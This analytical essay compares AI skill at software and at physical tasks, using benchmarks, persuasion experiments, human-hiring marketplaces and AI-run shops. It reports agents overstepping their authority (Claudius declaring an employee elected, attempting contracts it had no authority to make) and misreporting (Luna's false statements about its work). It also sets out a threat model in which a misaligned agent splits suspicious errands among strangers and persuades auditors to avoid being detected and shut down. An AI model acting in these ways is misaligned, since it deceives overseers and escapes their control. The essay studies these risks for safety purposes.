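If this explanation is right, AI systems should become skilled at any task that they can easily attempt many times and that a program can check, in software or elsewhere. Operating a device through its screen is one such task. Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes agents practising on phones, desktop computers and web browsers in up to 10,000 sandboxes running in parallel. A program checks the state of the device after each attempt, so it could confirm, for example, that an alarm is set for seven o'clock without judging how the agent set it.

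Legal argument is a harder case because, although it is digital, no program can run a brief and report whether it is right. Large amounts of legal writing are public, so the first stage of training should make a model fluent in it. But court decisions are a poor way to check its arguments. A court may take months to decide, its decision depends on the facts and on the other side's lawyers, and good judges disagree. Developers can pay lawyers to score the model's arguments, which is slow, or have another model score them, which rewards whatever that model rates highly. Software can check some parts, such as whether a cited case exists and contains the quoted words. If the explanation is right, models will improve faster at those parts than at judging which argument will persuade a court.

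This prediction is difficult to test because researchers also find it harder to measure a model's skill without an automatic check. Some of software's apparent lead over law could exist because progress in software is easier to see.

Robot walking is the opposite case, a physical task with trials that are easy to repeat. Engineers can simulate thousands of copies of a four-legged robot trying to walk at the same time. The simulator tracks every joint, so a program can score each copy on its speed and whether it stayed upright. A fall breaks nothing, and the next attempt can start at once. Engineers vary the friction, the slope and the robot's weight from copy to copy, so that what the robot learns doesn't depend on one exact version of the physics. They then load the trained controller into a real robot.

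Robots that learned largely in simulation can now walk over rough ground. This would be surprising if AI systems were good only at what they are made of. It is also an exception to Moravec's paradox, the pattern in which machines struggle most with physical skills that people find effortless. Walking is fairly easy to simulate because it mostly involves stiff legs pushing against the ground. Folding a towel is harder because cloth bends and slides in so many ways. If AI systems first become skilled at tasks they can practice on a computer, their ability at physical tasks should vary widely, and software's lead could shrink as simulators improve.

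The walking example supports the explanation more than it supports fears about agents. The controller that keeps a robot upright is usually a small, specialised network, separate from the language model that might tell the robot where to go. An agent wouldn't be able to walk just because another AI system had learned to. It would need access to a robot that already had such a controller.

### Native to language rather than software

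One could accept all of this and still object that AI agents are native to human language rather than to software. Language models learn first from human writing, and a tool call is also text. When Anthropic researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time. On this view, software is one of the things models can reach through language. People would then be as natural a channel as machines, since an agent can write to a courier as readily as to a command line.

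The first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, prepares it for conversation at least as well as for programming. Code is itself a kind of human writing, full of English words and comments to other programmers. The advantage in software comes mainly from the second stage, in which the model learns by trial and error. This is harder to do with people. A supplier who has refused an odd request will remember it when the agent asks again, so the agent can't try 128 wordings under the same conditions to find out which works best. People also give inconsistent answers, and they may agree to something and then not do it.

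Some ways of influencing people, however, can be tested quickly and often. An online advertiser can show thousands of people different messages in a day and count the clicks automatically. Developers can collect users' ratings of a model's replies and train on those. As with code, models could therefore become skilled quite early at winning clicks and approval. This is a reason to take experiments on AI persuasion seriously. Getting a stranger to do something burdensome or suspicious is much harder to practise.

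The objection does not refute the skill premise, which compares software only with the physical world. It is a stronger objection to the conclusion that code and networks are the easiest route to influence, because an agent could instead ask people for help. If an agent is nearly as good at working with people as with programs, its skill gives it little reason to prefer programs. The case for code would then depend on the mediation premise.

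## How far skill with software runs ahead of skill in the physical world

If AI systems became good at software because they could practise it easily, they should be worse wherever practice is difficult. Measuring the difference requires a common unit, and in July 2025 the research nonprofit METR tried using the time horizon. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared nine existing benchmarks. METR chose them because it could estimate how long people need for the tasks and scores for many leading models were public.

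### How METR estimated the horizons

METR assumed that a model's odds of success, meaning its chance of success divided by its chance of failure, fall by a constant factor each time a task gets twice as long for a person:

odds of success = e^(β × log₂(h / t))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the value of t at which it succeeds half the time), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's own software tasks, β averaged roughly 0.6, so doubling a task's length divided the odds of success by about 1.8. At that β, a model with a 100-minute horizon would succeed at 65% of 50-minute tasks and 35% of 200-minute tasks.

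METR fit both h and β for benchmarks with published scores for each task or level of difficulty. For benchmarks with only an overall percentage, METR assumed that β was 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would produce the published score.

METR took human completion times from whatever sources were available. It had paid professionals to attempt most of its own software tasks. For competitive programming, METR's Thomas Kwa used 8 minutes for an easy problem and 40 for a hard one, roughly the times he had needed when practising for job interviews.

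METR needed a different method for driving because a car isn't given a list of tasks. It used owners' records of how far Tesla's Full Self-Driving software drove before a person took over, and converted miles into minutes at 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. If takeovers come at random, with an average of k minutes between them, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). That chance falls to one half when t is 0.69k, so a car with a takeover every 100 minutes on average would have a horizon of 69 minutes.

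Software, science questions and mathematics contests had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing about as fast. Tesla's horizon was doubling only about every 20 months.

METR warned that the result for any single benchmark was fairly noisy. Many of the benchmarks had no timed human attempts, and the results depend heavily on the assumed task lengths. The study had hardly any domains with short horizons, so METR couldn't tell whether such domains would catch up or stagnate. Benchmark tasks are usually easier to train on than the work they represent. The comparison included almost no physical work other than driving.

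### From a gap to a lag

A 50-fold gap sounds enormous, but it may close quickly if the weaker skill is growing fast. Suppose a domain's horizon doubles at a steady rate. The time it needs to reach the level that another domain has today is:

lag = doubling time × log₂(gap)

A 50-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 50), which take 23 months at four months each. METR likewise put computer use about two years behind. At Tesla's rate of one doubling every 20 months, the same gap would take 9.4 years to close.

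| Gap | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 13 months | 5.5 years |
| 50-fold | 23 months | 9.4 years |
| 100-fold | 27 months | 11.1 years |

An error in the doubling time therefore matters more than an error in the gap. Making the gap ten times larger only doubles the lag, from 13 months to 27, while the slower growth rate makes the lag five times as long.

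The formula gives the time a lagging domain needs to reach the leading domain's present level, but the leading domain keeps improving in the meantime. If software's horizon doubles every four months and driving's every 20, the ratio between them doubles every five months. If the two started level, software's horizon would be about 28 times as long as driving's after two years.

### Weak at screens, strong at driving

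Two of METR's results fit the skill premise badly. Models were much worse at operating a computer through its screen than at programming, even though screen use is entirely digital. The other result concerns driving, which is physical. METR named only screen use as a domain with short time horizons, so the level of Tesla's software was not far behind, although it was improving slowly.

Waymo, which runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat in several American cities, was probably a better AI driver than Tesla. METR thought it was far ahead, but Waymo did not publish the data needed for the comparison. Since 2017, Waymo had claimed thousands of miles between human interventions. METR found the claim hard to interpret, but even 1,000 miles at 30 miles per hour is 33 hours of driving, which by METR's method would mean a horizon of 23 hours, far longer than any model's horizon on software in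 July 2025.

Models often misjudged positions on the screen. METR cites a finding that more than 75% of a sample of failed attempts involved inaccurate clicks. Driving also depends on vision, but a car has few controls, and Waymo had been testing on public roads for more than 15 years.

A 50% horizon also suits some kinds of work better than others. A programmer can run an agent's code, see that it fails and ask for another attempt. Nobody would ride in a car that failed on half its trips, so driverless cars have had to reach a level of reliability that software horizons don't measure. The horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises. Epoch AI, a research institute, calculated that a model with a software horizon of about an hour at 50% reliability had a horizon of around 15 minutes at 80%. Extending the same curve to 99% gave less than a minute, although METR's data were too thin to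 measure that directly.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, writes in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that self-driving cars are already much safer than human drivers. He gives no figures, and a safety record does not measure quite the same thing as METR does. A taxi that pulls over and waits for advice from a remote worker has kept its passengers safe but has not finished the trip alone. The operator also chooses which streets the taxi serves and in what weather. Within those limits, driving is a physical skill that companies already trust AI systems to perform with no human driver in the vehicle.

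### Screen use since 2025

AI agents' screen use has improved about as quickly as METR's trend implied. The original OSWorld benchmark consists of short desktop computer tasks that take a person a median of about two minutes. People completed about 72% of them, and in spring 2025 the best AI system completed a little over 40%. By August 2026, the model Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% on a later edition of the test, and the best agent 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

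*OSWorld 2.0*, a harder test from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, appeared in June 2026. It has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It has to follow a policy document, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges and look up an employee's details in an old report. While it works, a new email changes the claim. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that the agent should ask the user about before submitting the claim.

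*OSWorld 2.0* checks an agent's work at an average of 27 points per task. The *full* score is the share of tasks in which the agent passed every check, and the *partial* score gives credit for the checks it passed. The two scores differ greatly in results from Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the benchmark, all of which were obtained at the models' highest effort setting.

| Model | Full score | Partial score |
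|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | 44.3% | 77.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result when the benchmark came out. The leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 twice at the same setting without explaining the difference, so a ten-point gap between two models may mean little. Companies' own figures are even harder to compare. Steel.dev, which tracks such claims, lists a full score of 41.7% and a partial score of 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, but Anthropic had modified the tasks and grading. It also lists a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on a subset of the tasks.

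The full score is more informative when an unfinished job is worthless, as with an expense claim that nobody submits. But a misaligned agent might not need to finish, because changing half of a set of records could be enough to serve its purpose or do damage.

Agents also fully completed a smaller share of the longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of the models plotted in *OSWorld 2.0* completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. Agents forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. Inaccurate clicking was no longer the main problem. Agents spent less than 7% of their effort on noticing and repairing mistakes.

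METR's curve can turn these scores into very rough horizons. If every task took 96 minutes and β were 0.6, a full score of 20.6% would imply a horizon of about 20 minutes, and the two scores for Claude Opus 5 would imply 39 and 74 minutes. The horizon for screen use was around two minutes in March 2025, so reaching 20 minutes by June 2026 means it doubled every four and a half months, close to METR's trend. The calculation could easily be wrong by a factor of several, partly because the low scores on shorter tasks suggest that length is only part of what makes the tasks hard.

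Meanwhile, the time horizon for software tasks had grown beyond what METR could measure well. In May 2026, METR warned on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A 16-hour horizon would again be about 50 times the 20 minutes for screen use.

However, much of that gap may come from differences between the tests. METR's software tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, while in OSWorld 2.0 some information is hidden and the job changes halfway through. Real research work is closer to OSWorld 2.0 in this respect. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI estimated that by October 2026 its agents finished 46% of its researchers' two- to four-hour assignments without human intervention, up from 23% in March. That suggests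 a horizon of two or three hours, only a few times longer than the estimates for Claude Opus 5 on screen-based tasks. OpenAI was grading its own agents, and the assignments included communication and analysis as well as programming. The figure was 25% for writing the software that runs and serves models.

### Robot hands

Driving and walking require little handling of objects, the skill robots have the most trouble with. In December 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence attempted household challenges that the roboticist Benjie Holson had proposed, such as using a key, washing a greasy pan and turning a sock inside out. Its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports, on average, a success rate of 52% and completion of 72% of the steps. Most tasks required less than nine hours of new training data.

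The company tested its own model under conditions it chose. Some of the robots were stationary, although Holson had meant the tasks for mobile ones, and the robot could peel an orange only with a tool that the rules did not allow. The robot also received separate training for each task, whereas a person can turn an unfamiliar sock inside out right away.

*RoboDojo* (2026), an independent test built by academics at the University of Hong Kong, UC Berkeley, Tsinghua University and elsewhere, includes 42 simulated tasks. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, briefly had the highest average score. The newsletter Understanding Robots looked at the individual tasks and found that Astra did very well on those that needed knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with those that needed precise movements, such as putting tubes into a rack.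 The best specialised robot models had the opposite strengths. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* concludes that a couple more precision tasks could have put another model in first place.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced a similar test in November. Nine language models each controlled a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks, while a separate controller kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs per task and could keep only the notes and code they wrote. They were then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

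In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports that the best of the nine models, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine could steer the robot around packages in a warehouse without disturbing them. None put any laundry into the washing machine, and they placed a total of five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had squeezed the box between its palms rather than grasped it.

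Another simulated test, Robots' Last Exam, compares how models perform with and without the limits of a robot's body. It has 16 complete jobs in settings such as cafés, shops and laboratories. In one mode, the models controlled free-floating grippers that could go anywhere. Claude Fable 5.2 completed five jobs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed one. In the other mode, they controlled a simulated two-armed robot with realistic joint limits, and none of the nine models completed a job. Claude Fable 5.2 did complete 46 of 80 short tasks when it started from a prepared position. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm trọn vẹn công việc*, a Vietnamese news report on these results, attributes the gap between short tasks and whole jobs to the difficulty of coordinating actions over a long period. OSWorld 2.0 found much the same weakness in on-screen tasks, so some of what looks like physical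 clumsiness may be a general problem with long tasks.

Real robots run into problems that simulators leave out. One robot that could walk on almost any surface tripped on an unusually rough carpet. Small changes to the software around a model can also make a large difference. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which GPT-6 Astra or a closely related model had to make physical arms stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, at a median of 16.6 minutes each. With controls that let the same model send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10, at a median of four minutes. Even four minutes is very slow for a job that takes a person a few seconds.

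Progress may have sped up sharply in the autumn of 2026. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks on five robot benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. On precision tasks, Playground found no measurable progress during that year, then a 21-fold rise in the best system's odds of success. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it benefits if the field appears to be advancing quickly, and it reports that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. Its figures can't be used in the lag formula because they don't measure task length. But if the rise is real, a forecast for robots based on driving's 20-month doubling time would be far too slow.

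### Moravec's paradox and its critics

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He argued that this was because perception and movement evolved over about a billion years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On this view, people find reasoning hard because humans haven't had time to evolve to be good at it.

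Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives a more careful version, which he calls speculative. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, while storing the strength of every connection in a brain would take roughly 100 terabytes. The genome is therefore too small to encode finished skills. Evolution instead improved how the brain is built and how it learns, most of all for skills that were both ancient and important for survival and reproduction. AI developers who work on grasping are thus competing with a human brain that is extremely well tuned to learn it. The brain is not so well tuned for programming, and there developers can make up for poorer learning methods with far more data than any person sees in a lifetime.

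Erdil also explains that the old skills look easy because nearly everyone has them to a similar degree, and people tend to judge difficulty by how far the best performers exceed the average. He therefore expects automation to come sooner where equally trained people differ most in ability. In December 2024 he expected software engineering and the abstract parts of research to be automated before car repair, plumbing and surgery. He didn't consider all in-person work safe from automation, since teachers and pharmacists need little dexterity.

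Physical Intelligence puts more weight on the shortage of data about physical skills, which people can't easily put into words. Its own experiment partly supports this explanation. A model that hadn't first been trained on robot data received the same task-specific training and failed every task, completing 9% of the steps on average. Robots and simulators can gradually supply the data if that is the main shortage, but collecting it will help less than developers hope if the human brain's better learning methods matter more.

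Narayanan doubts that Moravec's paradox describes a real pattern, and says nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. He argues that AI researchers find neither kind interesting and mostly discuss tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, and that this selection produces the paradox. He also disputes that reasoning is easy for AI. He argues that it works well in closed domains such as chess but remains unsolved in open ones such as law.

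The objection about selection also applies to METR's comparison, since METR could only use existing benchmarks. Epoch AI mentions a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that uses chess instead of software. It would have given AI systems time horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s, when they could do almost nothing else of value. An average over "digital tasks" or "physical tasks" means little until someone specifies which tasks it includes.

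Narayanan worries that people who believe the paradox may take false comfort from it, assuming that robotics will improve slowly because it is hard. Computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until deep learning produced a sudden improvement around 2012. Playground's figures could be an early sign of something similar in robotics, although three months of benchmark results from one company are weak evidence.

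His criticism defeats the paradox as a law about which skills machines will acquire next. It weakens the skill premise much less, because that premise requires only a current gap between software and physical skill. In late 2026, the same general-purpose models that finish hours of research work fail to load a dishwasher in simulation. The gap is largest for grasping and for jobs that combine many movements. It is smaller for moving around a warehouse, and driving is an exception.

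The exception helps a misaligned agent less than it might seem to because, as with walking robots, the driving skill belongs to a separate system. An agent can book a driverless taxi, but the operator sets the terms and can refuse the booking or stop the car.

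## Acting through people and firms

An agent that can't load a dishwasher can still ask somebody else to do it. Under the mediation premise, agents can act this way, but intermediaries add cost, delay and chances of refusal. The most common intermediaries are people. How much they hinder the agent depends on whether it has to recruit a stranger or already gives orders to a firm's staff.

### An errand in four steps

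Suppose an agent needs someone to collect a box from a parcel locker and deliver it to an address across town. It has to find a person nearby, give them a reason to help, explain the job, and check that the box arrived. Any of these steps can go wrong. The only people who answer may live in another city, or the fee may be so high that they suspect a scam. The instructions may leave out the locker code, and the photograph sent as proof of delivery may show the wrong door.

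If each step works 80% of the time and one failure ruins the errand, the chance of success is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

The 80% is only an illustration. The agent can improve its odds by asking more people, but each of them might also raise questions, for example by complaining to the website that advertised the job or by calling the police. Suppose that the chance of this is 10% per person. If n people try independently:

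chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − 0.59ⁿ

chance that at least one raises questions = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

| People asked | At least one succeeds | At least one raises questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 10% |
| 3 | 79% | 27% |
| 5 | 93% | 41% |
| 10 | 99% | 65% |

An agent that has time to wait can do better by asking one person at a time and stopping when the box arrives. With a limit of five people, it still succeeds 93% of the time but asks only 2.3 people on average, and the chance that someone raises questions falls to about 20%. This approach is slower, since each failed attempt may take a day.

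If the errand is innocent, the agent can answer a question with a short explanation. A question is riskier for a misaligned agent, because it could lead somebody to read the agent's logs and cancel its login. This risk is much greater in long plans. If a plan needs ten such errands and the agent asks five people for each, all ten errands succeed 48% of the time, but at least one of the fifty people raises questions more than 99% of the time.

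The assumption of independence favors the agent, because five people who receive the same wrong locker code will all fail. But the 10% may be too high, since most errands are dull and nobody has a reason to ask about them. An agent could also divide a suspicious job among several people who each see only a harmless part. For this reason, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents in digital and physical settings, recommends that marketplaces check combinations of tasks as well as single ones.

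### Paying, tricking and asking

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI system would have plenty of ways to get people to help it. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* mentions paying, blackmailing, tricking and simply asking them, and compares such a system to crime bosses who ran their organisations from prison. It also gives two examples of models influencing people without trying to. Many users demanded the return of ChatGPT-4o, which tended to flatter them, after OpenAI switched it off, and another language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist.

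*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a more general argument. Suppose developers let an AI system talk to only one person, Alice, and hope to get new technology from it through her. To build something no human could have designed, Alice will have to do many things she doesn't fully understand. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the system then has arms and legs, and "we call those arms and legs 'Alice.'" On this argument, any channel that lets the system be useful also lets it do harm, even if the system isn't a brilliant manipulator.

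However, people are less dependable than arms and legs, because they refuse, make mistakes and report what they have seen. A volunteer who maintains a software project has already rejected an agent's code. Crime bosses in prison rely on associates who know them, fear them and expect a reward, and some of those associates later testify against them. The Halloween crowd shows that false information can move people, but an agent with a purpose would need them to go to a particular place and do a particular thing there.

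Alice is a better example than the crowd because her job is to follow the system's suggestions. Her employer has already found her, paid her and told her to cooperate. She is also unlikely to question a strange instruction if her employer wants the system to give them. The argument is therefore more convincing about people who already work with an AI system than about strangers it would have to recruit.

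### How well AI systems persuade

An agent that has to recruit strangers would benefit from being persuasive, and recent models are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and others, covering 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and participants weren't told whether their partner was an AI or a human.

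The human persuaders included ordinary survey workers, the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The table compares each group with a control group that chatted with a model about a nonpolitical topic.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
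|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. After this coaching, they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

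Most of the AI models' advantage seems to have come from producing more text. Their replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants were also nearly unable to tell when a partner was giving them false information, which would help an agent trying to deceive someone.

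The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, participants gave an average of 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking to the model, an increase over three times as large.

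These effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. The models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. This fading would matter if an agent needed a helper to stay loyal, but not if it only needed someone to run an errand that takes an afternoon.

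Persuading a stranger to carry a box is very different from what these experiments tested. The participants had signed up for paid surveys and agreed to have a conversation. The money was a small windfall and went to a charity they had probably heard of. Nobody asked them to do anything suspicious. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that persuaders must first reach people, and that many messaging systems require accounts and verification.

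Persuasion also improves only one of the errand's four steps. If a persuasive agent gives someone a good enough reason 95% of the time instead of 80%, the whole errand succeeds 49% of the time instead of 41%. Even perfect persuasion would raise that only to 51%. The researchers mention that persuasion could matter much more when the targets are the people who audit an AI system. An agent that convinces an auditor gets past the check on everything it does afterwards, and wouldn't need anyone to cross town.

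### Marketplaces where agents hire people

An agent can also offer people money, and the website RentAHuman has existed for that purpose since February 2026. It lets agents search for people by skill, location and price, post jobs, and hold payment until the work is done. Agents can connect through an API or the Model Context Protocol, the standard described earlier. The platform claimed 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, and JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gives a later figure of 776,000, also from the platform.

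*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that an agent that hires people gains all of their physical abilities, such as driving cars and moving objects. Whether it gains them in practice depends on how many jobs people complete, but the available studies mostly count advertisements.

For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 job listings publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 had come through the API or the Model Context Protocol. This suggests that software posted them but doesn't prove that an agent chose the jobs, because a person can use either channel. Some accounts posted about every half minute. One listing asked for someone to deliver a particular item to a named place in Barcelona at an exact time. A series of others asked people to telephone an organisation and send their answers to an address where a program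 would read them.

Listings offered a median of $25 per worker and attracted a median of 29 applications. But requesters had marked only 37 listings as completed, and 35 of those showed no worker hired. The study's figures for the number of filled places are inconsistent, but its comparison of posting channels puts the share of places filled below 1%. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot, but the requester never accepted the application or paid.

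Only 14 of the February listings required a worker to be on site. The rest allowed remote work, such as opening accounts or following people on social media, so agents and their owners were often hiring people for digital tasks. In many of these jobs, the worker supplies something an agent lacks, such as an identity document or an account that passes as human. The UK AI Security Institute had this kind of help in mind when it wrote about "human enablers".

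Physical jobs were more common by the end of May. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 981 listings, all but one of them from RentAHuman. It excluded advertisements for services and other listings that weren't jobs, and 48.5% of the remaining 779 required physical action. The platforms labelled 72 of these as coming from an agent or bot, and 75% of those required physical action, compared with 45% of the 676 labelled as coming from a human.

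These labels are weak evidence. The 72 agent listings came from only 20 displayed names, and 30 of the listings were for research fieldwork. In February, the same label had marked every listing that came through a software channel as "human". Even so, most of the customers seem to be people, although the platform was built for agents to hire people.

YeckehZaare mainly examines how requesters check the work, the fourth step of the errand. Of the 779 listings, 37% asked for a photograph, 31% asked workers to prove their identity and 11% asked for evidence of where they had been. Among the agent listings, 57% asked for a photograph. Such requirements make the result easier to check, but they may also put off applicants and leave a record of what the requester wanted.

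Neither study followed jobs to completion, and requesters had cancelled 404 of the 779 by the time of YeckehZaare's search. According to Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human*, a $40 job to collect a parcel in San Francisco attracted 30 applicants but had not been done two days later. The article also reports one verified success, in which the head of an AI start-up was paid to check computer files for access keys. Futurism's *Boss Moves* describes a Wired reporter who offered his services at $20 an hour, well under the site's default of $50, and heard from nobody.

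The platform can also refuse a job. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules, such as flagging any job that moves the conversation to another messaging service, and tested them on the February listings. The rules flagged 52 listings, of which 51 were abusive. A site could keep out the crudest jobs this way with little effort, and it could also suspend an account that posted too many of them, though a careful agent could reword its requests to avoid the rules.

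So far, these marketplaces support the mediation premise. They have nearly solved the problem of finding people, and they make it easy to offer payment. But there is little evidence that agents regularly get physical work done through them, and the sites are less than a year old. Ordinary couriers and tradespeople have taken orders online for years, and an agent with a browser and a payment card can book them without any special platform.

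### When the firm has already said yes

An embedded AI, which has a standing role in a firm, avoids much of the errand's difficulty. When a delivery company makes an agent its dispatcher, the company has already found the drivers, and their wages give them a reason to go. The agent only has to give the instructions and check the result. If each step worked 80% of the time, both would work 64% of the time. The company also has address labels, scanners and a phone number for drivers who get lost. If these raise each step's success rate to 95%, the errand succeeds 90% of the time with a single driver.

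The drivers are probably less suspicious, too. Someone who would report a stranger's request to move an unmarked box may not question the same job on the day's list. Similarly, an agent authorized to place orders for a purchasing department can have steel delivered by sending a form that the supplier receives every week, without persuading the supplier or breaking into anything. Some writers expect industrial growth to go through a stage in which AI systems direct human workers, before robots take over the work.

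A firm can also notice and stop trouble more easily than a collection of strangers can. Its employees can compare notes, its accountants look for unexplained spending, and somebody has the authority to switch the agent off. It is hard to judge in theory how these advantages and disadvantages balance, but a few shops have put AI agents in charge.

### A fridge run by an AI agent

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and the AI evaluation company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack. When it needed something moved, it messaged Andon Labs, whose employees restocked the fridge. They also posed as the wholesaler, which Claudius had no way of knowing.

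The physical work seems to have gone fairly smoothly because people had agreed in advance to do it, but Claudius failed at the business. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and employees talked it into discounts. At one point it announced it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer, and for a while it told customers to send money to an account it had made up.

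Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the experiment's second phase, describes a much better shop. Newer models ran it, with access to a web browser and software that kept track of customers and showed what each item had cost. Anthropic also made Claudius follow procedures, such as researching a product before quoting a price and delivery date, and found this among the most useful changes. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

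A second agent, added as chief executive, helped less. It reduced discounts by about 80%, but approved requests for lenient treatment of customers roughly eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that both agents had the same weakness because they ran on the same model, and that their training to be helpful made them too generous. This matters for any firm that plans to have one agent supervise another.

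The agents also tried to do things they had no authority to do. They were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee pointed out that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. Claudius tried to hire a staff member as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. After a muddled vote on what to name the chief executive, it declared that an employee had been elected chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to take back control.

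In both phases, humans delivered the goods and stocked the shelves. Anthropic also withheld a payment interface in the second phase so that Claudius always had to ask a human before buying anything. The improvement in profits is therefore weak evidence of what an agent would do if it could spend freely.

### Shops with human staff

Andon Labs gave its next agent more authority. The agent, named Luna, manages Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 and sells books, candles, games and other small goods. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. It advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired staff for the shop. Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where another agent has recruited staff in much the same way.

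Luna could therefore get shelves stocked every morning without paying for each errand or persuading anyone again. But it still relied on a company run by humans. Andon Labs had signed the lease, and Fortune (2026) reports that the two full-time workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay. They have the usual legal protections and could complain to a human employer if Luna's instructions were dangerous or absurd.

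Hiring went better than running the shop. KTVU reports muddled staff schedules and large, unnecessary orders. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of incidents, adds that Luna made false statements about what it had done and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. In *On Running a Real Business*, a page it wrote for the shop, Luna complains of broken tools and suppliers who stopped replying. Even when an agent has a shop and a budget, suppliers can evidently still refuse it by not replying.

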